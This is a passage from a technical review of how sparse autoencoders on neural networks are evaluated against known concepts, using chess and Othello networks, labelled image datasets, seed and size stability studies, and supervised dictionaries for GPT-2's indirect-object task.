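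Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these limits. Their hierarchy and correlations are simplified, they don't know the right settings for a language model, and real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They suggest building synthetic models in which concepts are not single directions, such as ones where concepts occupy curved surfaces, and comparing how SAEs train on each kind of model with how they train on a language model. If training on the language model looked more like training on the curved model than on the linear one, this would be evidence against the linear hypothesis of a kind that the present benchmark can't produce.

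## Tests on trained networks with recorded or annotated concepts

Researchers can test an SAE on a trained network by comparing its feature values with a record of the concepts present in each input. They cannot compare its columns with the true directions, because nobody knows those directions. The record can be derived from the rules in board games, and comes from human labels in some image collections.

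### Networks trained on board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two transformers (the kind of network behind most language models), one trained on written lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it between two of their own. The chess network was trained on 16 million human games, character by character, in notation such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The Othello network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither network was given the board positions, but a program can work out the exact position at any point by replaying the moves.

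The concepts are yes-or-no properties of that position. For chess, 768 properties give the location of the pieces (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares). Another 140 concern strategy: 64 for the squares the opponent threatens, 64 for the squares the player can move to, and 12 single properties, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing its king). Othello has 128 properties, because each of the 64 squares can hold the player's disc or the opponent's.

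Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth of eight layers, and scored them in two ways. *Coverage* takes the feature with the highest F1 for each property and averages these F1 scores. A feature counts as firing if its value exceeds a certain fraction of its maximum, and the researchers try ten fractions and keep the best. *Board reconstruction* allows several features per property:

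1. On 1,000 games, label each feature with every property that is present in at least 95% of the cases where the feature fires.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property is present whenever any feature with that label fires.
3. Compute the F1 of each predicted board, ignoring empty squares, and average over all positions.

Suppose five features each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a white knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the best F1 for this property is 0.33. Together, the five features detect the knight perfectly. When features represent configurations of pieces, such as "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3", coverage is therefore low and reconstruction is high. Karvonen and colleagues found many such features.

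| Extractor | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

These scores cover only the location of pieces and discs. The paper's appendix gives lower chess scores for the best SAE, 0.41 and 0.67, so the exact gap between the SAE and the probes is uncertain. With either set of scores, the activations contain nearly all the information about the board in linear form, and most properties have no single feature that matches them well.

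### What the text alone gives away

An extractor can score well on some properties without finding any representation of the board. After the first layer of the chess network, probes find very little information about the position. But an SAE trained there reached a reconstruction score of 0.52 when Karvonen and colleagues counted every piece. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so features that track only how far the text has progressed can reconstruct much of the board. When the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Excluding these pieces and empty squares lowered the linear probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. The chess scores in the table exclude pieces on their starting squares.

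Garg (2026) builds a similar control for probes on Othello in *How High Is 0.6?*. A description of the game that records who placed each disc but ignores later colour changes predicts a square's state with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for black, white and empty squares reaches only 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. With "mine" and "theirs" in place of black and white, the same kind of description reaches 81% and the probe 99%. Garg calls the gap between the control's score and the best possible score the headroom, and calculates that the "mine"/"theirs" probe covers 92% of it.

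The same comparison would be useful for SAE features for Othello. A feature that fires whenever the player has placed a disc on a square would often match the square's current owner, even if it ignored every change of colour. Comparing against the network with random weights does not rule this out, because training may make a network store the list of moves more clearly.

The highest possible coverage score for Othello also seems to be below 1. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used the same evaluation code and reports that it leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, three per square, so a perfect SAE would score only 0.67. If this applies to the 2024 scores, as Cao and colleagues imply, the best SAE's coverage of 0.52 is equivalent to 0.78 on a scale that reaches 1, and the probes' 0.99 must have been calculated differently.

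The ceiling would also explain why the random network's coverage is as high as 0.27. An average position has about 34 discs, about 17 per player, so a typical property is true in about 27% of positions. A feature that always fires would have an F1 of about 0.42, or 0.28 after counting the missing third of the properties as zeros. An SAE could therefore reach 0.27 without learning anything about the board.

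### When the network may not represent the property

A low score is evidence against an SAE only if the activations contain the property, as the strategic properties in chess illustrate. The table gives F1 for probes and coverage for SAEs, on both the trained network and one with random weights.

| Property | Probe | SAE | Probe, random weights | SAE, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
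| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The SAE's low coverage of 0.38 on forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, may be partly due to the network, since even a probe trained with labels reaches only 0.68. Karvonen and colleagues infer that the network does not represent such properties linearly, and leave open whether it represents them at all. The network only has to predict the next character of a game, and it may do so without a general concept of a fork. Probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 groups of properties, so a perfect extractor could not be expected to reach a coverage of 1 on those groups.

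High scores need the same caution. An SAE on a random network detects whether the player still has a queen almost as well as one on the trained network, probably because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on. For the ability to give check, the SAE scores only 0.02 higher on the trained network than on the random one, even though the probe shows the information is there. The perfect score for being in check may only mean that the network copies the plus sign that marks every check in chess notation.

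The result for en passant is more convincing. This pawn capture is legal only immediately after certain pawn moves, and the notation does not mark it. Coverage is 0.90 on the trained network and 0.06 on the random one.

### Later results on the same games

Several later papers support using probes as a reference for Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a probe identified the state of squares with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, its accuracy was only 33%. The network therefore seems to have no second linear copy of the board that an SAE could find instead. *MetaOthello* (2026) shows that linear probes also work, though somewhat less accurately, on networks that learned several versions of the rules at once.

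Being able to read the board from a network does not prove that the network uses it as the state of the game. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which an Othello network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but rule it out after another opening that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this problem, so the training games can determine whether the board computed from the rules also correctly describes the network.

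Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, scored the neurons of chess networks in the same way, which provides another baseline. Single neurons in an ordinary network reached a coverage of 0.36 and a reconstruction score of 0.61 without any extractor. An SAE with 4,096 features reached a coverage of 0.45 on a smaller network. When they used a similar number of extra parameters to widen a layer instead, its neurons reached a coverage of 0.53. Their own design, which sends each token through a few of several sparse subnetworks, reached a coverage of 0.43 and a reconstruction score of 0.84. On this test, an SAE has a modest advantage over plain neurons, and changing the network can improve scores as much.

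The games have been less helpful for choosing between types of SAE. Bussmann and colleagues found that the best chess scores of Matryoshka SAEs and four other types were fairly similar, and that Matryoshka SAEs did worse at an L0 above 150. They suspect this is because the chess network has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active features are a large share of its capacity. On Othello, Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE at an L0 of roughly 220 and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. These results are compatible because the chess comparison lets each type use its best L0, while the Othello comparison holds L0 nearly constant, which can make a type look bad only because it works better at a different L0.

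The board-game networks resemble language models in architecture and training. They show that SAEs can miss concepts that a trained transformer represents linearly, even when nobody designed the activations to be difficult. But the size of the gap may differ for language. A few hundred properties can completely describe a board but not a text. Board properties are also not very sparse. In an average Othello position, about 34 of 128 are true, which may lead an SAE to use one feature for a whole configuration because this reduces the number of active features.

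The choice of properties also affects the result. One chess feature fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. This is a sensible concept, but the list of properties contains only the more general one of being able to capture the queen, so the feature adds little to the coverage score.

### Matching groups of features to image labels

People have to label the concepts in a photograph because no program can compute them by rule. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used two labelled collections. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as breast pattern and bill shape. COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the output of CLIP and DINOv2, two vision networks that turn an image into a vector.

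Their matching method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds a group of features for each attribute. It reduces every feature to on or off and adds one feature at a time. To choose a feature, the recommended version uses F₀.₅, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision than to recall:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Suppose that images 1 to 6 out of 10 show a bird with a striped breast, and an SAE has three features.

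| Feature | Fires on images | F1 | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 to 8 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

1. Feature A has the highest F₀.₅, so the method selects it. Images 5 and 6 remain unexplained.
2. The method scores all features again, this time against images 5 and 6 only. B fits them perfectly and joins the group.
3. The group fires if A or B fires, which is exactly on images 1 to 6. F1 has risen from 0.80 to 1. No further feature can improve it, so the search stops.

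With F1 in place of F₀.₅, the search would have started with C and stopped at 0.86, because C leaves no gaps to fill and adding features cannot remove its false alarms. (The published formula for the final score joins the features with "and", but the algorithm uses "or". With "and", A and B together would never fire.)

The main experiments allow at most three features per group. In a test on one SAE with a limit of 20, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. Choosing features that complement each other also raises the score. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 features on COCO and a limit of ten per group, the method scored 0.34, while taking the ten features with the highest individual F1 scored 0.08.

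These scores are F1 averaged over all attributes, minus the score of an untrained SAE of the same size to correct for chance matches. All trained SAEs scored well below linear probes on the same vectors, as they did in the board games.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute's label because it tracks something that usually accompanies the attribute. For example, the feature that best matched "sports ball" in one SAE fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, one of which contained no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They kept 2,933 bird pairs, with changes such as a plain breast becoming spotted, and 2,534 scene pairs, in which one kind of object disappears.

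The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched groups respond in the right direction. A group counts as active if at least one of its features fires. For each pair, its response is 1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if the edit switches it off, and 0 otherwise. The score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average response of the groups for added attributes and Δ_rem is the average for removed ones.

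Suppose that 100 edits turn plain breasts into striped ones. The group for "striped" switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The group for "plain" switches off in 30 pairs and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20. The score is 0.55 out of a maximum of 2. The maximum is 1 for the scene pairs, which only remove objects.

Klotz and colleagues also computed the scores for untrained SAEs and for random activations. TAPAScore dropped almost to zero in both cases, and the matching score fell clearly. Other common measures did worse. One, based on how similar the images behind each feature are, barely distinguished trained from untrained SAEs. Another, based on whether similar images remain close together in the SAE's features, gave untrained SAEs higher scores. This control is valuable because SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score close to fully trained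 ones on several evaluations, as Shi and colleagues note.

TAPAScore is evidence that changing the image changes the features, but it does not show that the network uses those features.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that only the right groups respond. On average, groups for attributes that an edit should have left unchanged switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low and conclude that it does not explain the high TAPAScores. That seems right, since random changes in both directions would cancel in the average. But 21% is high for a test of selective response. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits, since reviewers in a blind check rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed.

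### Larger dictionaries

The two scores can lead to different choices for the number of features in an SAE. The table summarizes the results for CLIP with groups of up to three features.

| Images | Type of SAE | Match with labels | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | TopK | Best at 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| Birds | BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Similar to the match |
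| Birds | Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Similar to the match |
| Birds | JumpReLU | Rises from 256 up to 4,096 | Roughly constant |
| Scenes | TopK, BatchTopK | Levels off around 512 to 1,024 | Falls at larger sizes |
| Scenes | JumpReLU | Levels off around 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |
| Scenes | Matryoshka | Stable or rising at large sizes | Best at 2,048, then level |

Label matching and response to edits conflict most clearly for TopK SAEs on birds. The best size by labels alone is 2,048 features, but at that size the matched groups already respond much less reliably to edits than those of smaller SAEs. Across all types and sizes, SAEs that matched the bird labels better also tended to respond better to edits. For scenes, the correlation between label matching and response to edits was close to zero with groups and negative with single features.

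The tennis example suggests an explanation. A wider SAE has more specialized features, and the matching procedure picks those that best fit the labels, including features for typical surroundings. If an edit removes the ball but leaves the racket and the court, a feature for the surroundings may keep firing. Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE does not correct for this, because balls and tennis courts really are correlated.

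Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized SAEs, but larger ones did not always do worse. With DINOv2, the declines were milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes. Karvonen and colleagues had found that chess and Othello SAEs with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096. They compared features only with labels, however, so their result does not show whether the wider SAEs would also respond better to a change of one piece.

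The labels limit both image scores. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most strongly activated the matched group lacked the label because the orange was on the underside of the bird. The features captured the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", one of the top images was striped but had the wrong label. Both errors lower the score in the same way, although a person can tell them apart.

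The image experiments show that a feature can match a concept's labels well but respond poorly to the concept itself. This is also a risk in text, where concepts occur together just as often. The experiments do not establish how wide an SAE for a language model should be, because CLIP and DINOv2 are vision networks, the largest SAE had 4,096 features, and each image gave only one vector. A language model has activations at every token, so a similar test on text would also have to specify where in a sentence a feature should respond. Text is easier to edit than photographs, but changing only one concept can still be difficult. For example, changing "accepts" to "accepted" changes the tense and also removes the information that the subject is singular.

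## Why language models have no agreed list of concepts

Every test so far started from a list of concepts. Researchers wrote the list for the synthetic models, the list for the board games came from the rules, and people labelled what they saw in the photographs. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Annotators can label a text for tense, topic or tone, but the network may compute with other variables. An extractor can produce a list, but that list depends on the random seed, the number of features and the type of extractor.

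### Human labels and the network's variables

A feature that people can easily name may describe the data rather than the network's computation. In a thought experiment from the debate about SAEs, a network draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws an animal from these numbers. An SAE trained on activations from the second half may find one feature for giraffes and another for elephants, because one active feature per drawing is a sparser description than fifty. The giraffe feature could have a perfect F1 even though the second half has no variable for giraffes. Given suitable values for the fifty numbers, the second half would draw a unicorn even if it had never drawn one.

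The chess experiments used a network with random weights as a control, but that control can't settle the question here. Training creates the fifty numbers, so giraffes may form a cluster only in the trained network, even though its second half has no variable for them.

The objection is weaker for a network that does many unrelated things. If drawing animals is only one of them, an SAE of limited size may not have room for a thousand features that each stand for one animal. Fifty features that fire together take up less space, so the SAE may learn those despite the sparsity penalty. The match between its features and the network's variables then depends partly on the SAE's width.

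Networks may also use variables that no annotator would think of. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for features of Gemma-2-2B that accompany operations on the prompt. In one task, the prompt repeats a string of random words, and the model has to produce the word that followed the string the first time. In a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, they associated five features with this task and 22 with applying rules about invented words such as "storpist". None of these were among the 2,828 features they selected for facts about cities and countries. A list of topics and grammatical properties would leave out "copy the word that came next last time", so an SAE scored against that list would get no credit for finding it.

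### Features that change with the random seed

If activations had one correct decomposition and SAEs found it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values would learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on several language models. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

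Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable rather than noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its firing well. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. If we used the first SAE as ground truth, we would count the second as having missed a concept, and if we used the second, we would count similar failures in the first. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the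 model uses.

The overlap depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. It was lower for SAEs with more features or more active features, and higher after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five SAEs with only 15 features each matched on 93% of them under a looser criterion. But 15 features can only coarsely summarize a language model.

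The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a close match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features.

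*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a less pessimistic explanation of the differences between seeds. Its synthetic test used 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run found a different one. If the unstable features of a language-model SAE arise in the same way, different runs find the same subspace but divide it into different features. We could then test whether a method recovers the subspace, but not whether it recovers individual concepts within it.

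### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough SAE would produce a definitive list. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity.

One way to test completeness is to move single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicates it. An SAE with 1,536 features on GPT-2 small had 657 features without a close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually lowered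 the error. The error kept falling with every doubling of SAE size up to 98,304 features, so there was no sign that the list was close to complete.

To test atomicity, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first. The meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 columns as a combination of about four out of 2,304 simpler directions. The column for "Albert Einstein" broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

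The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence for incompleteness, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the columns. Directions can also overlap because their concepts are related, even if the network represents each concept as a unit. For example, the Einstein feature may share a component with features for other German scientists without the network building it from "German" and "scientist".

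There is nonetheless good reason to expect large SAEs to combine concepts. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input shows one coloured shape. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and two of them fire on each input. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one fires on each input. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, even though the network represents only six concepts. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the size of an SAE to suit the task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

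### Consistency as a criterion

Song and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that researchers should measure consistency between runs and try to improve it. If features change from run to run, other groups cannot replicate findings about them, and someone has to name the features again after each run. Many uses of SAEs, such as removing a feature to suppress a behaviour, also assume that the feature is more than an accident of one run. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is good enough for exploration, but they want stability measurements to support claims about causes or safety.

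Their score applies the direction form of the MCC to two trained SAEs instead of one SAE and the true directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Two sets of random directions of this size would score roughly 0.16, so chance explains little of the agreement. Average similarity fell from 0.96 for the most frequent group of features to 0.51 for the rarest. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched features were from 1 to 10, the group with the closest directions averaged 8.3 and the most distant group averaged 1.7.

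The average similarity of 0.80 seems to contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same language model. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since the 42% is the share of features above a strict threshold. But the SAEs probably differed in consistency too, since 83% of matched pairs in the data from Song and colleagues had a similarity above 0.58. Their SAEs were half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's, used a different part of the network, and had settings chosen to maximize consistency.

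The evidence that consistency can stand in for recovery comes from synthetic data, where Song and colleagues could compute both. The two scores rose together during training and ended at similar values when the SAE had as many features as there were concepts. With 160 features for 80 concepts, however, recovery was 0.95 and consistency only 0.77. This is partly because the recovery score excludes the 80 spare features, while the consistency score requires matches for all 160. An SAE can therefore appear unstable even when it contains nearly all the right directions.

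As the hedging example showed, runs can also agree on a wrong answer. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives the same directions every time on the same data, up to sign, so it would get a perfect consistency score whether or not those directions were concepts. Repeated SAE runs could also agree on "blue square" and eight similar combinations. The synthetic tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because they gave each TopK SAE the correct number of active features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, recommends reporting stability across seeds but presenting SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

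### Concepts that are not single directions

The disagreements so far are about which directions to list. If some concepts are not directions, the type of extractor partly determines which concepts can appear on the list. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows this by working out where in activation space a feature can fire.

A ReLU feature fires when w·a + b is above zero, so it fires for every activation a on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU feature moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Both therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all others. In a TopK SAE, only the K features with the highest scores fire, and which ones these are depends mainly on the direction of the activation. The region where a feature fires can therefore have a more complicated shape, but the SAE uses the same number of features for every input, which suits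 concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points in a plane. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin from the rest, but not those closer in. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on one of the outer clusters but never exceeded 0.5 on one of the inner ones. This ceiling would result if the line that captures the target cluster also captures two others of equal size, since precision is then a third and recall is 1. TopK features did rather poorly on both clusters.

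A second experiment used five clusters, with between 6 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active features exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better by using more features for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an extractor called SpaDE for such data. It measures the distance from an activation to learned points and activates the features for nearby points, with no fixed limit on how many. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the plane. It also had features that perfectly detected parts of speech in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower.

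These results depend on what counts as a concept. In all the experiments, a concept was a cluster, and each input belonged to exactly one. A sentence can be a question, be in French and mention a dog, and SpaDE's advantage may not carry over to concepts that combine in this way. The experiments show that extractors trained on the same activations can find different concepts because of their design, even with the right width and enough data.

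Other concepts may form curves or surfaces, known as manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can do so globally, with a small group of features that spans the space containing the manifold, or locally, with each feature covering one part of the manifold.

The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, show how much this can affect a score. In a local solution with one feature per day, the feature for Monday has an F1 of 1. In a global solution, a feature might point from the centre of the circle towards Monday and fire on everything less than 90 degrees away. It would then also fire on Sunday and Tuesday, so its F1 for Monday would be 0.5 if all days were equally common. The global features together may still determine the day exactly, but a score that matches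 single features to single days would give only 0.5 to an extractor that found the whole circle this way.

Searching for concepts as clusters instead of directions has not produced an agreed list either. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) searched nine language models for dense clusters of any shape. In a typical layer, the clusters covered only about 45% of tokens, and coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. Qwen models of different sizes had similar clusters, but clusters from different model families corresponded only weakly. The method's settings came from work on vision, so better settings might cover more tokens. Even so, a list made for one family of language models might not fit another.

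### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definitive list may exist despite this variation. They assume the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with non-negative strengths and at most K directions active at once, and that small groups of directions are never close to linearly dependent. They prove that no other list can reproduce every activation with fewer than K active features, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K. They call the features on the definitive list atomic.

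The proof requires every set of K features to occur together somewhere, with strengths that vary enough. The coloured shapes violate this condition because no shape is both red and blue. This is why the list of nine combinations can be sparser than the list of six concepts. Text has many such exclusions. For example, a verb form is rarely both past and present.

A second theorem concerns SAEs that are too small for the full list. If the number of active features is right and the data are varied enough, an SAE with m features recovers every feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. This guarantee is weak, because if frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, it covers only on the order of √m features, or about 64 for an SAE with 4,096. But it would explain why SAEs learn different but overlapping sets of features,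 since larger SAEs would recover more of the list and different training data would change which features are common.

A version of this theorem for hierarchies predicts that a general feature that splits as an SAE grows will eventually reappear. A medium-sized SAE has limited space, so it does best by combining the general concept with each specific one, as in absorption. A larger SAE has room to represent them all separately.

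Peng and colleagues tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The results agreed with the predictions:

- About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. PCA directions from the same collections matched in at most 15% of cases, and usually in about 1%.
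- In the smallest SAE, a feature for words beginning with "a" caught 96% of those beginning with "ab". At 2,048 features, the corresponding feature caught only 24%, and at 131,072 it caught 95%.

The drop in the middle disappeared when the smaller SAEs had more active features. This fits the evidence in *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 mixes concepts, and suggests that some of the splitting in earlier work was avoidable. Leask and colleagues saw larger SAEs combine concepts, as in the "Einstein" result, but Peng and colleagues expect even larger SAEs with a suitable L0 to separate them again. In their SAEs, the typical similarity between features for different two-letter beginnings fell from 0.14 at about 32,000 features to 0.01 at 131,072.

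They also argue that manifolds are compatible with atomic features, because a group of single directions can trace a curve if their strengths vary together. Small groups of their features reproduced curved arrangements of dates and colours.

If the same results held for the internal activations of language models, researchers could build a list from the features that persist across sizes and data sets. They would still have to show that the network uses those features, because a giraffe feature could also persist if giraffes were common in all the data. Embedding models are also an easy test, since their purpose is to represent what a text is about. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as the natural next step. The list might also differ between models. Of the 131,072 features in the largest SAE on one embedding model, about 11,000 (8%) had a closely correlated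 counterpart in the other model.

### Models built with known concepts

Another approach is to write the list before training the language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that they trained on labelled concepts. To make the labels, they extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged the tags into a library of over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label new text and applied it to more than a trillion tokens.

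The design extends concept bottleneck models. Just before the output, a module splits the activation into known concepts, a part for concepts outside the library, and a remainder. In simplified form,

a = c₁v₁ + … + c_n v_n + s + r

Here cᵢ is the strength of the i-th known concept, vᵢ is its direction, s is the part for unknown concepts, and r is the remainder. The score for a token y is the inner product of a with the token's output vector u(y), so the i-th known concept contributes exactly cᵢ(vᵢ·u(y)). At this point in the network, we know which concepts contribute to the prediction and by how much.

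Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the concept module did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted the labels more accurately. These results make it less likely that such models will remain too limited for practical use.

A model like this could provide much of the ground truth that ordinary language models lack. Researchers could train an SAE on the activations after the module and compare its columns with the known directions, as in SynthSAEBench, but with concept frequencies and correlations from real text. They would have to treat the known concepts as a partial list, because s and r also carry information. The labels describe passages rather than single tokens, so they would be a poor guide to exactly where a feature should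 fire, and the strengths cᵢ would be a better one.

A method that recovers concepts built into a model might still fail on concepts that a model learns on its own. The module gives each concept one direction by design, while an ordinary network might arrange the same concept in a circle or spread it over several directions. Earlier layers of Steerling-8B may also compute with different variables and convert them into the library's concepts only at the end. The improvement with scale does not rule this out, since training rewards the model for predicting the labels.

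The experiments by Madsen and colleagues include models with and without the concept module, so researchers could check this more directly. They could train probes for the same concepts on both kinds of model, then compare how well the probes detect each concept, which layers it appears in and how many dimensions it occupies. If the two kinds of model differed greatly, a benchmark built on installed concepts would mainly measure how well an extractor recovers the designers' format.

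## Comparing sparse autoencoders with supervised extractors

For a narrow task, researchers may know which concepts matter even without a complete list. They can label those concepts, compute features from the labels and compare an SAE with these supervised features. The comparison makes the SAE's score easier to interpret. If an SAE reaches an F1 of 0.6, it is close to a supervised extractor that reaches 0.65 on the same activations, but far behind one that reaches 0.98.

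### A supervised dictionary for one task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) built such a reference for GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out how the network solves this task. Some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) detect which name occurs twice and where, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The three attributes of a prompt that matter are therefore the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of them comes first.

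Makelov and colleagues approximate each activation by the average activation ā plus one vector per attribute:

a ≈ ā + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order = object first)

The vector for Mary is the average activation over all prompts with Mary as the indirect object, minus ā. This works because names and order vary independently in their prompts. If Mary mostly appeared with John, the average for Mary would contain part of John's vector. They recommend a regression for such cases. To change Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's.

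They put supervised features and SAEs through three tests.

1. *Approximation.* Replace the activations with their reconstructions and check whether the network still prefers "Mary" to "John". Then remove only what the reconstruction explains, and check whether performance drops as far as it does with ā in place of every activation.
2. *Control.* Change one attribute by removing and adding a few features. Compare the network's prediction with its prediction after inserting the activation from a real prompt about Mike.
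3. *Interpretability.* Compute each feature's F1 for single attribute values and for combinations, such as "Mary is the indirect object and comes first". Then check whether the features with a high F1 are the ones that affect the output.

The control test does not assume that the SAE has a feature for Mary. For each prompt, a search picks the features whose exchange brings the activation closest to the target, so an SAE with separate features for "Mary, mentioned first" and "Mary, mentioned second" can still pass. An edit could also succeed by replacing nearly the whole activation. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues compute how much each removed feature contributes to the reconstruction:

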